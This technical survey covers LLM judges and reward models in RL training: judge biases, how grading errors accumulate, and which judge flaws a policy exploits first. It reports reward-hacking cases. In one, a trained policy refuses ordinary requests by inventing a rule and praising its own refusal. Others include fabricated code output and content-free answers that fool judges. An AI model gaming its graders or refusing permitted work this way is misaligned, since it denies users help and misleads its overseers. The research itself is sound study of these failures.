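Giving GPT-4o an expert's answer to the questions it had got wrong brought kappa back up to 0.83, so most of the loss came from not having the correct answer rather than from those questions being harder to grade. Giving it its own answer lowered agreement on these questions, because it then compared both candidates with a wrong solution. Another judge, Phi-4, had a kappa of −0.08, slightly worse than chance, on the questions it had got wrong, and reached 0.75 with an expert's answer.

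A reference answer helps a judge only if it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 reference answers that MT-Bench supplies for its 40 maths and reasoning questions and found that 15 were incorrect or supported by invalid reasoning. When they gave judges deliberately wrong references, the judges rejected many correct answers.

These judges date from 2024. Current ones could answer many more of the questions, but they probably have the same weakness on harder ones. This matters for training because, on a hard prompt, one wrong answer that the judge accepts can get the largest advantage in its group.

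### Position, length and self-preference

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, such as first in a pair. To measure it, researchers show a judge the same two answers in both orders and count how often the choice changes. Krumdick and colleagues did this with every pair and recorded a tie when the choice changed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shuffles the order at random, which stops position from favouring one side overall, but position can still sway individual verdicts.

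A criterion's position in a list can also affect how it is judged. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judging criteria one at a time with judging the whole list in a single call. When given the whole list, a small judge accepted criteria more often at every position, with much larger increases in the early and middle parts of the list than near the end. A larger judge's decisions changed much less.

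*Length bias* is harder to isolate because, as with the SAT essays, longer answers often contain more. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found length bias in judges, and some evaluation methods now correct scores for length. Showing the answers in both orders doesn't reduce length bias, because changing the order doesn't change which answer is longer.

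*Self-preference* means that a judge overrates its own answers. Giving its own answers a higher average score doesn't prove self-preference, since those answers may be better. Krumdick and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only answers that experts had marked wrong. On average, judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The gap was especially large when judges had no reference answer or used their own as the reference, and giving them an expert's answer reduced it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* notes that later work linked self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, as well as to the model family that wrote it. Both findings are a concern for setups like DeepSeek-V4's, in which the policy grades its own answers.

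### Halo in judges that score several criteria

Judges often score several criteria in one reply, which can allow a halo effect, as it does with human examiners. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) tested this on news summaries by treating a grader's scores for two criteria as if they came from two graders, then computing alpha. A high value means that the grader hardly separates the criteria. Two judges separated the four criteria about as sharply as experts did, but they grouped them differently. Crowd workers gave nearly the same score for all four.

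Sunkavalli tried to separate halo effects from real links between good qualities using a many-facet Rasch model, which McManus and colleagues used on medical examiners. If the errors that remain after fitting the model are still correlated across criteria, that suggests a halo effect.

Sunkavalli first compared judges on the Portuguese essays with people on the English ones, and the judges appeared to show at least as much halo as the people. When both marked the same traits on the same kind of English essay, the judges showed less halo than the people. On one set of essays the median correlation was 0.19 for the judges, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the second comparison came after the first result was known and because the values depend on how the model is fitted.

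An experiment on the judges alone gives firmer evidence. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each criterion in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The judges and essays were the same, so scoring the criteria together must have produced much of the original correlation. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* describes a related problem, in which the verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria listed, even for the same answer.

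### Similar agreement, very different policies

All these tests use fixed answers, but during training the policy changes its answers in response to the judge, which soon has to grade text unlike anything in the tests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the usual agreement test predicts the outcome of training.

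The researchers chose a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores and measured their agreement with it on 738 other examples. Some of the small judges gave a score at once, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges began by imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning, but two were trained only by reinforcement learning on the scores. The researchers then trained policies against each judge and had the gold-standard judge grade the results, much as Gao and colleagues had done with reward models.

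| Small judge | Agreement with the gold standard (alpha) | Gold-standard score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell after an early rise |
| The same, given rubrics | 0.897 | Reward hacking again |
| 4 billion, reasoning, imitation first | 0.859 | Rose to a very high level |
| 8 billion, reasoning, imitation first | 0.893 | Rose to a very high level |
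| 4 billion, reasoning, no imitation | 0.851 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, reasoning, no imitation | 0.860 | Reward hacking |

Nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the top score from the judge that trained them, but only two of these six judges produced policies that the gold standard also rated highly. Agreement did not predict which judges would do so. The two judges with agreement of 0.859 and 0.860 had opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking.

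The high scores were also misleading. The policy trained from Llama 3.1 8B with the smaller successful judge refused ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, on the grounds that they broke the platform's rules. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the response had ended, added a note praising the refusal as correct and clear, and made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. All 100 outputs that the researchers inspected followed this strategy. It took time to appear, with scores climbing slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster.

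The gold-standard judge kept rewarding these refusals even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to target them. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training and which compares pairs of answers on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing part, ahead of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5, but 39.1% on its hard prompts. Policies that started from two other models did not match these results, so not every policy learns a trick that works this well on other judges.

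This policy succeeded by the experiment's own measure, since both the training judge and the gold standard gave it high scores. Only people reading the answers found the problem. The agreement test could hardly have revealed it, because the 738 examples came from ordinary models, which are unlikely to invent a rule and then praise their own answers for following it. Even a judge that agreed perfectly with the gold standard would have given this policy high scores.

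Judges can also become less accurate without being tricked. Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from older, weaker models to difficult maths problems, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy fell in all nine combinations of judge and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on the newer answers raised accuracy in every case, so at least part of the loss came from the change in answers, though the newer answers may also be harder to judge. The same kind of change occurs when the model being judged improves during training.

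### Accuracy, ties and the resulting policy

Zhang and colleagues studied smaller differences between judges. They varied how a judge reported its verdicts, then measured the quality of the verdicts and of the resulting policies. They trained two small policies to answer medical and scientific questions, using scores from two judges, and then had a stronger model grade the policies. They measured accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models.

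One experiment compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings led to the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, which is weak evidence, because 16 coin tosses would give at least 10 heads about 23% of the time. With the larger judge, ratings led to the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they made that judge less accurate in all four settings tested and, in most settings, made its written critiques less likely to support its verdicts.

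The probable reason is that ratings produce fewer ties. GRPO learns only from differences in score within a group of answers, and true-or-false verdicts often give several answers the same total. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the other two score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings. A somewhat less accurate judge that separates the answers can therefore train the policy better than a more accurate one that gives most of them the same score.

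In other comparisons, the more accurate way of judging did tend to produce the better policy. Judging the whole list of criteria at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and gave the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. Having the judge state its verdict before its critique gave the best policy in 12 of 16 cases and the highest accuracy in five of eight. One explanation from Zhang and colleagues is that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it to a wrong verdict. Many of the differences between policies were about as small as the variation between repeated runs, so the study shows only that accuracy is an incomplete guide to training results.

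### Graders who share a bias also agree

Automated judges can agree because they make the same mistake. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, the judges' scores for acceptable language correlated with each other at 0.36, as did people's scores, but the correlation between judges and people was only 0.21. The judges' scores evidently reflected a shared standard that differed from people's. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such cases.

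Automated judges can come to agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement between the judges (measured by alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts showed no detectable change.

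Agreement between judges and people can mislead. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges trained on human evaluations inherit the evaluators' biases. Suppose people grade 100 answers and mistakenly accept ten wrong ones because those answers are long and fluent. A judge that makes the same ten mistakes and no others agrees with people on all 100 answers, while a judge that grades every answer correctly agrees on only 90. A developer who chose by agreement would pick the first judge, and training a model with it would reward wrong answers that are long and fluent.

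## Which grading errors cancel out and which accumulate

Two judges can make the same number of mistakes and still train very different policies, because a policy learns mainly from mistakes that follow a pattern. Wang and colleagues' formula helps identify which mistakes follow a pattern by treating a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise.

Random errors in a judge's scores average out if they are independent from one grading to the next. If these errors have a standard deviation of one point on a ten-point scale, their average over 10,000 gradings of one kind of answer is typically about 0.01 points from zero. If the judge also consistently scores that kind of answer 0.1 points too high, averaging does not reduce that error.

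Some errors are the same every time the judge sees a particular text, so grading the text again doesn't remove them. In best-of-N selection, if eight answers are equally good and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of one point, the judge overrates the winner by about 1.4 points on average. If the errors were random each time, a second grading would probably show that the winner is ordinary, but a judge that repeats its errors would rate it just as highly. One overrated text teaches a policy little, since the policy will probably never write the same text again. But if many overrated texts share a phrase or a layout, every new answer with that feature gets the same undeserved credit, so the updates favoring that feature add up.

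### Random errors in accept-or-reject grading

With marks of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, the expected reward of a right answer is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, called the true-positive rate (TPR). The expected reward of a wrong answer is the false-positive rate (FPR). The gap between them is

expected reward gap = TPR − FPR = 1 − FPR − FNR

where FNR is the false-negative rate. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J.

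A grader's J is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect grader has a J of 1, while one that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. If that grader is equally likely to reject any right answer and equally likely to accept any wrong one, its errors shrink the advantage of being right by 30% but don't reverse it. The advantage disappears only when the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and reverses only when it accepts wrong ones more often.

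*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models how this affects GRPO. In the model, the share of wrong answers to a prompt falls toward zero if J is positive, stays constant if J is zero and grows if J is negative. Halving a positive J roughly doubles the number of steps needed, but training still ends with the same policy.

They tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and deliberately reversing some of the marks. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

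| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicted. The runs ended with the noisier policies still behind, so they don't show that noisy training eventually catches up.

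At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. A likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the marks. Suppose the policy solves each problem 12.8% of the time. A grader that makes only false negatives then accepts about 4% of answers, and right answers have an average advantage about 1.6 higher than wrong ones. A grader that makes only false positives accepts about 74%, and the difference is 0.7. At the start of training, the grader with false negatives therefore gives a signal more than twice as strong as the one with false positives.

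Other experiments have found that some models tolerate grading errors and others don't. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty graders. In one of them, Lv and colleagues reversed the marks on 40% of questions, which leaves a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the marks were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30% of the marks, although the resulting J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

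The distribution of errors within a group of answers also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues could reverse every mark in up to 15% of groups and stay within two points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual marks lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Unanimous groups may explain part of this difference. If a grader reverses all eight marks in a unanimous group, the marks are still equal and the policy doesn't change. If it reverses each mark independently 10% of the time, 57% of such groups will contain at least one reversed mark, and those errors will change the policy.

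### Gains from random rewards

If the grader tosses a coin for every answer, J is zero and the marks contain no information about which answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

*Spurious Rewards* traces the gain to *clipping*, a rule that limits how far one update can raise the probability of each token (the small piece of text that a model writes at each step). The limit is a multiple of the old probability. If the multiple is 1.2, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. According to the paper, this favours habits that the model already has, even when the rewards are uninformative. For example, Qwen2.5-Math has a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, and its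 answers are more often right when it does.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They derived an upper limit on the clipping effect and concluded that the effect is too small to act as a learning signal. Clipping made the policy's answers more predictable, but that alone did not make them more accurate. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, whereas Shao and colleagues had found little improvement outside the Qwen family.

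A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On newly generated calculation problems, training gave stable gains only when the rewards were correct. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorized answers and looks for the layers of the network that retrieve them.

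The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the prompts were mathematical. When the prompts came from ordinary chatbot conversations, the model improved little on one maths benchmark and got worse on another.

The cause is unsettled, but in all three explanations random rewards bring out something the model could already do rather than teaching it which answers are right. A higher benchmark score therefore doesn't prove that a noisy grader's marks were informative. A comparison run with random marks, on problems written after the model was trained, would be much better evidence. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiment, where J was zero, the gain was only 0.6 points.

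### Errors that a policy can reproduce

Real graders seldom make errors at random. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested automatic checkers for mathematics by rewriting correct answers in equivalent forms. A checker accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, depending on its settings. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. These errors recur whenever the policy writes the same kind of answer.

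In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and patterned grading errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which got about 20% of the sums right before training and about 90% after training with a perfect grader. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. For a patterned error, they made the grader accept any answer that contained a chosen word, even if the sum was wrong.

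When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of otherwise normal working. The grader then accepted nearly everything, so the marks within each group were equal and learning stopped. When the word was "python", the policy wrote imitation computer code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training. How often the policy uses the rewarded word at the start also affects the outcome.

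The grader's initial error rate did not predict these results well. In another version, the grader accepted wrong sums slightly above or below the right answer, and training reached a plateau. Egashira and colleagues then had the grader accept near misses on only one side, which made it more accurate at the start but produced worse policies. Errors on one side all pull the policy's estimates the same way, while errors on both sides pull them in opposite directions.

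False negatives that follow a pattern do less harm to accuracy, because a model can learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that misled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. The models still learned a habit from the grader's error, but it affected the form of their answers more than their correctness.

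Errors tied to particular questions have less effect, because the policy can't carry them over to other questions as easily. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak tests for computer programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20. Wrong answer keys do more harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

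Occasional correct grading can limit the damage without removing the habit of using a wrongly rewarded word. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader on every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they needed the perfect grader on every second step. In most cases the policy still learned to use the rewarded word, but combined it with correct working.

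### How a small bonus grows

A KL penalty limits how far a habit that graders mistakenly reward can spread. With the penalty, the best policy is the starting policy reweighted by exp(reward / β) and rescaled, where β is the strength of the penalty. When grades vary, the reward in this formula is the expected reward. Noise drawn fresh for each grade averages zero, so it drops out, but a consistent bonus stays in the exponent.

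Suppose a phrase appears in 2% of a policy's answers and the judge gives those answers 0.1 extra. Answers with and without the phrase otherwise earn the same rewards. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.1, the bonus multiplies the weight of answers with the phrase by exp(1), or about 2.72. Their share becomes 0.02 × 2.72 / (0.02 × 2.72 + 0.98), which is about 5%. With a weaker penalty, β at 0.02, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148, and the same bonus raises the share to about 75%.

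The formula also shows why, with a KL penalty, random errors can lower a model's final accuracy as well as slow its training. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A grader with a J of 0.5 halves the reward gap between right and wrong answers, which has the same effect as doubling β. If 1% of answers are right at the start and β is 0.2, the best policy is right 60% of the time under a perfect grader but only 11% of the time under the noisy one, however long training lasts.

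Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion, so their prediction that noise changes only the speed of learning applies to training without a KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarize, trained models with a KL penalty for a fixed time. Random grading errors lowered the models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. A separate test suggested that part of this loss came from leaving out clipping.

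### Why true quality can rise and then fall

The exponential formula can produce the rise and fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022, even from one rare error. Suppose 90% of a policy's answers are wrong and earn 0, and 9.9% are right and earn 1. The remaining 0.1% are wrong but contain something the judge overrates, so they earn 1.2.

| β | Right answers | Overrated wrong answers |
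|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 84.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

At first, the policy raises its score mostly by taking probability from ordinary wrong answers, so a higher score nearly always means a better answer. Once those have almost disappeared, it can raise its score only by replacing right answers with overrated ones. Someone who stopped at a β of 0.1 would see a large improvement and might conclude that the judge was sound.

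Work since 2022 has shown that this curve is only one of several outcomes. Training with Egashira and colleagues' accept-or-reject graders led to delays and plateaus as well as collapses, depending on the pattern of the graders' errors.

Wang and colleagues produced the split between score and quality by adding a known bias to a rubric judge. While training Qwen3-4B on medical questions, they gave a bonus of 0.5 to answers that praised themselves. The model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. Six of their eight combinations of bias and dataset led to reward hacking. In the other two, the model did not learn to exploit the bias during the run, so a consistent bonus does not always accumulate.

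### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The damage from an error depends on the policy as well as the grader. Shang and colleagues analysed this for a policy that chooses among a fixed list of answers to one prompt. Each answer has a *logit*, a number that determines its probability relative to the others. In the simplest version of their model, the logit changes at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

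Training makes an answer less likely when it scores below the policy's average. If that average is 0 and a grader gives a poor answer −0.5 when it deserves −1, the answer still becomes less likely. Such an error is usually *benign*, meaning that it has little effect on learning. The exception is an error that gives the best answer a low score, because the policy then moves away from the answer it should learn.

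Errors on improbable answers also matter little, because the low probability makes the rate small. Shang and colleagues prove that this holds even when every answer contributes to each update, so it does not depend on the policy rarely sampling those answers. Their guarantee covers a limited period of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the answers must be. It is consistent with the table above, in which an error on 0.1% of answers eventually takes over under strong optimization, because the guarantee applies only before a rare answer has had time to grow.

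An error can also be *beneficial*, meaning that it helps the policy reach the best answer sooner. Suppose the best answer deserves a score of 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer deserves 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and the remaining probability is spread over many bad answers that deserve −1. With correct scores, the average reward is −0.62. The mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284, while the best answer's grows at only 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016. Probability shifts to the mediocre answer, and the best answer becomes less likely at first. Once the mediocre answer has nearly all the probability, the average reward is close to 0.8 and learning almost stops.

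If the grader mistakenly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the best answer has a positive advantage, so the policy moves directly toward it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

The same mechanism makes some errors harmful even when they don't cause reward hacking. If a grader gives a common bad answer a middling score, the policy can get stuck on it for a long time, even though the best answer still scores higher. An error that scores a bad answer above the best one is worse, because switching to the best answer would then lower the policy's reward.

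Shang and colleagues asked the language model Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions in each answer, such as starting with a verb. Some runs gave half credit for following one instruction, and others gave credit only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, half credit could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while all-or-nothing credit could lead it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes usually worked. Some policies, however, learned both instructions with half credit and failed without it. Half credit can be especially useful when the policy almost never gets everything right, because all-or-nothing credit then gives it almost nothing to learn from.

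### Predicting which reward model will work

If some errors are harmless, a test of reward models should not count all errors equally. The standard test, *ranking accuracy*, is the share of examples in which the reward model scores the preferred answer above the alternatives. Shang and colleagues changed it so that a wrong ranking doesn't count against the reward model if all the rejected answers score below the policy's current average, because those answers are unlikely to gain probability anyway.

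In one experiment, four small language models were trained against each of 13 reward models, and another reward model was used to measure true quality. The adjusted accuracy was usually better than the standard one at predicting which reward model would produce the best policy. Even so, its correlation with the improvement in quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to examples with improbable answers did not consistently help, which suggests that errors on rare answers are not the main reason ranking accuracy predicts so poorly.

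Part of the difficulty is that the exponential formula depends on how much better one answer is than another, and a ranking shows only which is better. The choice of test answers also matters. Accuracy on a public benchmark was a much weaker guide than accuracy on examples from the training set, as one would expect if the effect of an error depends on what the policy tends to write.

The theory makes strong simplifications. It covers one prompt at a time, assumes exact updates instead of estimates from a few samples, and uses a much simpler policy than a neural network. The proof about mediocre answers also assumes that raising one answer's logit has no direct effect on another's. In a language model, answers share parameters, so rewarding one also makes similar ones more likely. Shang and colleagues show that this sharing can help if the mediocre answer resembles the best one, but can keep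 the policy from ever reaching the best answer if raising one's logit lowers the other's.

Shared parameters also affect which errors count as rare. A policy may write thousands of answers that contain the same phrase. Each has a tiny probability, but together they may make up 2% of what the policy writes. A grading error on one of these answers hardly matters, but a grader that mistakenly rewards the phrase makes the same error on all of them.

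## Which of a judge's errors a model finds first

Even if a judge has many flaws, a policy may exploit only a few of them, because errors on answers the policy almost never writes do little harm at first. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that many judges, including commercial ones, accept some answers with no content. They noticed this flaw when a training run collapsed into such answers. Developers can test a judge for it before training, but the test doesn't show which of these answers a policy will learn to give.

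In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on maths, using a small language model to judge the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. On a fixed test, fine-tuning the judge raised the share of its acceptances that were correct from 68% to 73%, and the share of right answers it accepted from 49% to 62%. But the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge and not the original. Its best average score on six maths benchmarks was 57.3 with the original judge and 55.6 with the fine-tuned one.

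### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues propose that a policy first exploits whichever flaw earns it the most undeserved rewards at the start of training. They call this quantity *exposure*:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × false-positive rate for that pattern

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 2.13% of them, and that the judge accepts 61% of the time, earns about 3.3 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.59% of them, and that the judge accepts 90% of the time, earns about 1.4. A test of the judge alone would rank the rarer pattern as more dangerous, but the policy would get more than twice as many rewards from the common one.

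To test this idea, Lyu and colleagues controlled how often a policy wrote each pattern. They chose 14 kinds of empty or content-free answer and fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with these patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every pattern had each share once. A pattern's frequency therefore didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

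They then trained these policies against seven judges, all of which saw the correct answer. Of the 36 main runs, 24 combined four judges with easy and hard prompts, nine tested three further judges on hard prompts, and three used a policy without planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of accepted wrong answers showing it rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

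In all 12 runs where the policy exploited a pattern, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure, which is a pattern's frequency multiplied by its false-positive rate. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six of these runs, and the most frequent pattern in only two. In five runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency. The 12 runs share only three starting policies, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent runs would.

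The false-positive rate is a better guide to whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. Among the 24 runs with the first four judges, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one 97% of the time, and a higher false-positive rate 94% of the time. Predicting more exploitation for judges with lower overall accuracy gave the right order only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance.

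Exposure also helps explain Huang and colleagues' result. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both of their judges on hard prompts. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, but it accepted two of the content-free patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

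### Predictions made before training

Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten more runs before starting them. In six of these runs they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted the model would find one pattern first, and either frequency or the false-positive rate predicted it would find the other first. The table shows one run for each pair.

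| Pair | Share of the policy's answers | Judge's acceptance rate | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| A | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| B | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| B | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| C | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| C | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six runs, and roughly when. In the main runs, doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the time before the policy exploited it, from about step 138 at an exposure of 2 to about step 67 at an exposure of 4. Exploitation began within the predicted window in every run, but the windows were wide. For a predicted start at step 82, for example, the window ran from step 44 to step 153. Exploitation consistently began early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

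The other four runs repeated earlier ones with one pattern blocked by a rule, as a developer might do after discovering a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would win next in three of the four, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In the fourth, the judge accepted 30% of answers with the pattern that exposure predicted and 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the pattern brought little extra reward.

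In two of these runs, the blocked pattern was the one the policy had originally exploited first. Blocking it delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, because the policy found another flaw. Repairing the most dangerous flaw may therefore delay exploitation only briefly if other flaws have nearly as much exposure.

### Why hard prompts matter

The policy exploited the judge only on hard prompts, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their prompts, and found exploitation on hard prompts in seven pairs and on easy prompts in none. Even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on easy prompts.

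Each accepted exploit has a larger advantage on a hard prompt, but a pattern gains probability only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. The exploitable judges accepted far more answers to easy prompts than to hard ones, so a content-free answer with a 50% chance of acceptance does better than average on a hard prompt and worse on an easy one.

Exposure does not account for this comparison. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the acceptance rate with the expected advantage, the score ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 99% of the time. They caution that difficulty may not be the only cause, because their hard and easy prompts came partly from different sources.

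*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, reports a related result from a simpler experiment. The company trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write short texts that met stated requirements, and secretly added a bonus for including an unrelated word. When the model had to meet every requirement to earn any credit, which it almost never managed, half of its answers contained the word by step 38. Reaching that share took 47 steps when the only requirement was one the model already met, and 58 or 77 steps when it could improve gradually.

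This suggests that hacking spreads fastest when the policy can learn little from the real task, whether because the task is too hard or because it is already solved. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the original model solved the easy prompts about 76% of the time, so better answers could still earn more reward.

### When another flaw takes over

Exposure predicts which flaw a policy exploits first, but the policy may later switch to another. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy went on to exploit another pattern, and each time the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the earlier one. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the policy had switched from the pattern it exploited first to the other one by step 300.

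The group average explains the switch. At the start, the judge accepts only about a fifth of answers to hard prompts, so a pattern with a 61% acceptance rate beats the average. Once that pattern fills most of each group, the average rises toward 61% and the pattern loses its advantage. A pattern with a 90% acceptance rate still beats the average, and it spreads if the policy still writes it occasionally. In one run, the pattern the judge accepted more often had disappeared from the policy's answers by then, so the first pattern remained.

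How often a flaw comes up strongly influences which one the model finds first, but over a longer run, how often the judge accepts a flaw matters more. A short test run could therefore be misleading about where training will end.

### Patterns that are very rare

None of the runs without planted patterns led to exploitation within 300 steps. This is unsurprising, because only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers showed any of the 14 content-free patterns. Even if a judge accepted every one, the policy would receive fewer than 0.03 such rewards per step, about 1/70 of the lowest exposure at which it exploited a pattern in the main runs.

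Prime Intellect argues that rarity only delays exploitation. In another experiment, its model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a bonus whenever it used a particular word, so the runs differed mainly in how often the model used that word before training.

| Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|
| 7.81% | 11 |
| 1.56% | 18 |
| 0.47% | 44 |
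| 0.31% | 45 |
| 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

With 128 answers per step, the rarest word earned only about 0.2 bonuses per step at first, yet it spread to nearly half of the stories, so the lowest exposure in Lyu and colleagues' study is not a general safety limit. But the word was still about 15 times as common as all 14 of Lyu and colleagues' patterns together had been in their original model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a pattern that appears once in 10,000 answers. A policy might never produce such a pattern on a prompt where it earns a reward.

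### A judge with a known bias

Content-free answers are easy to recognize and always wrong, but many of the features that judges overrate also appear in good answers, which makes it harder to tell when hacking begins. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, the system behind their self-praise experiment, to study this problem. One judge scores each answer against a rubric. Another checks for a chosen feature and adds 0.5 to the score if it finds it. The researchers can track the original score and the bonus separately.

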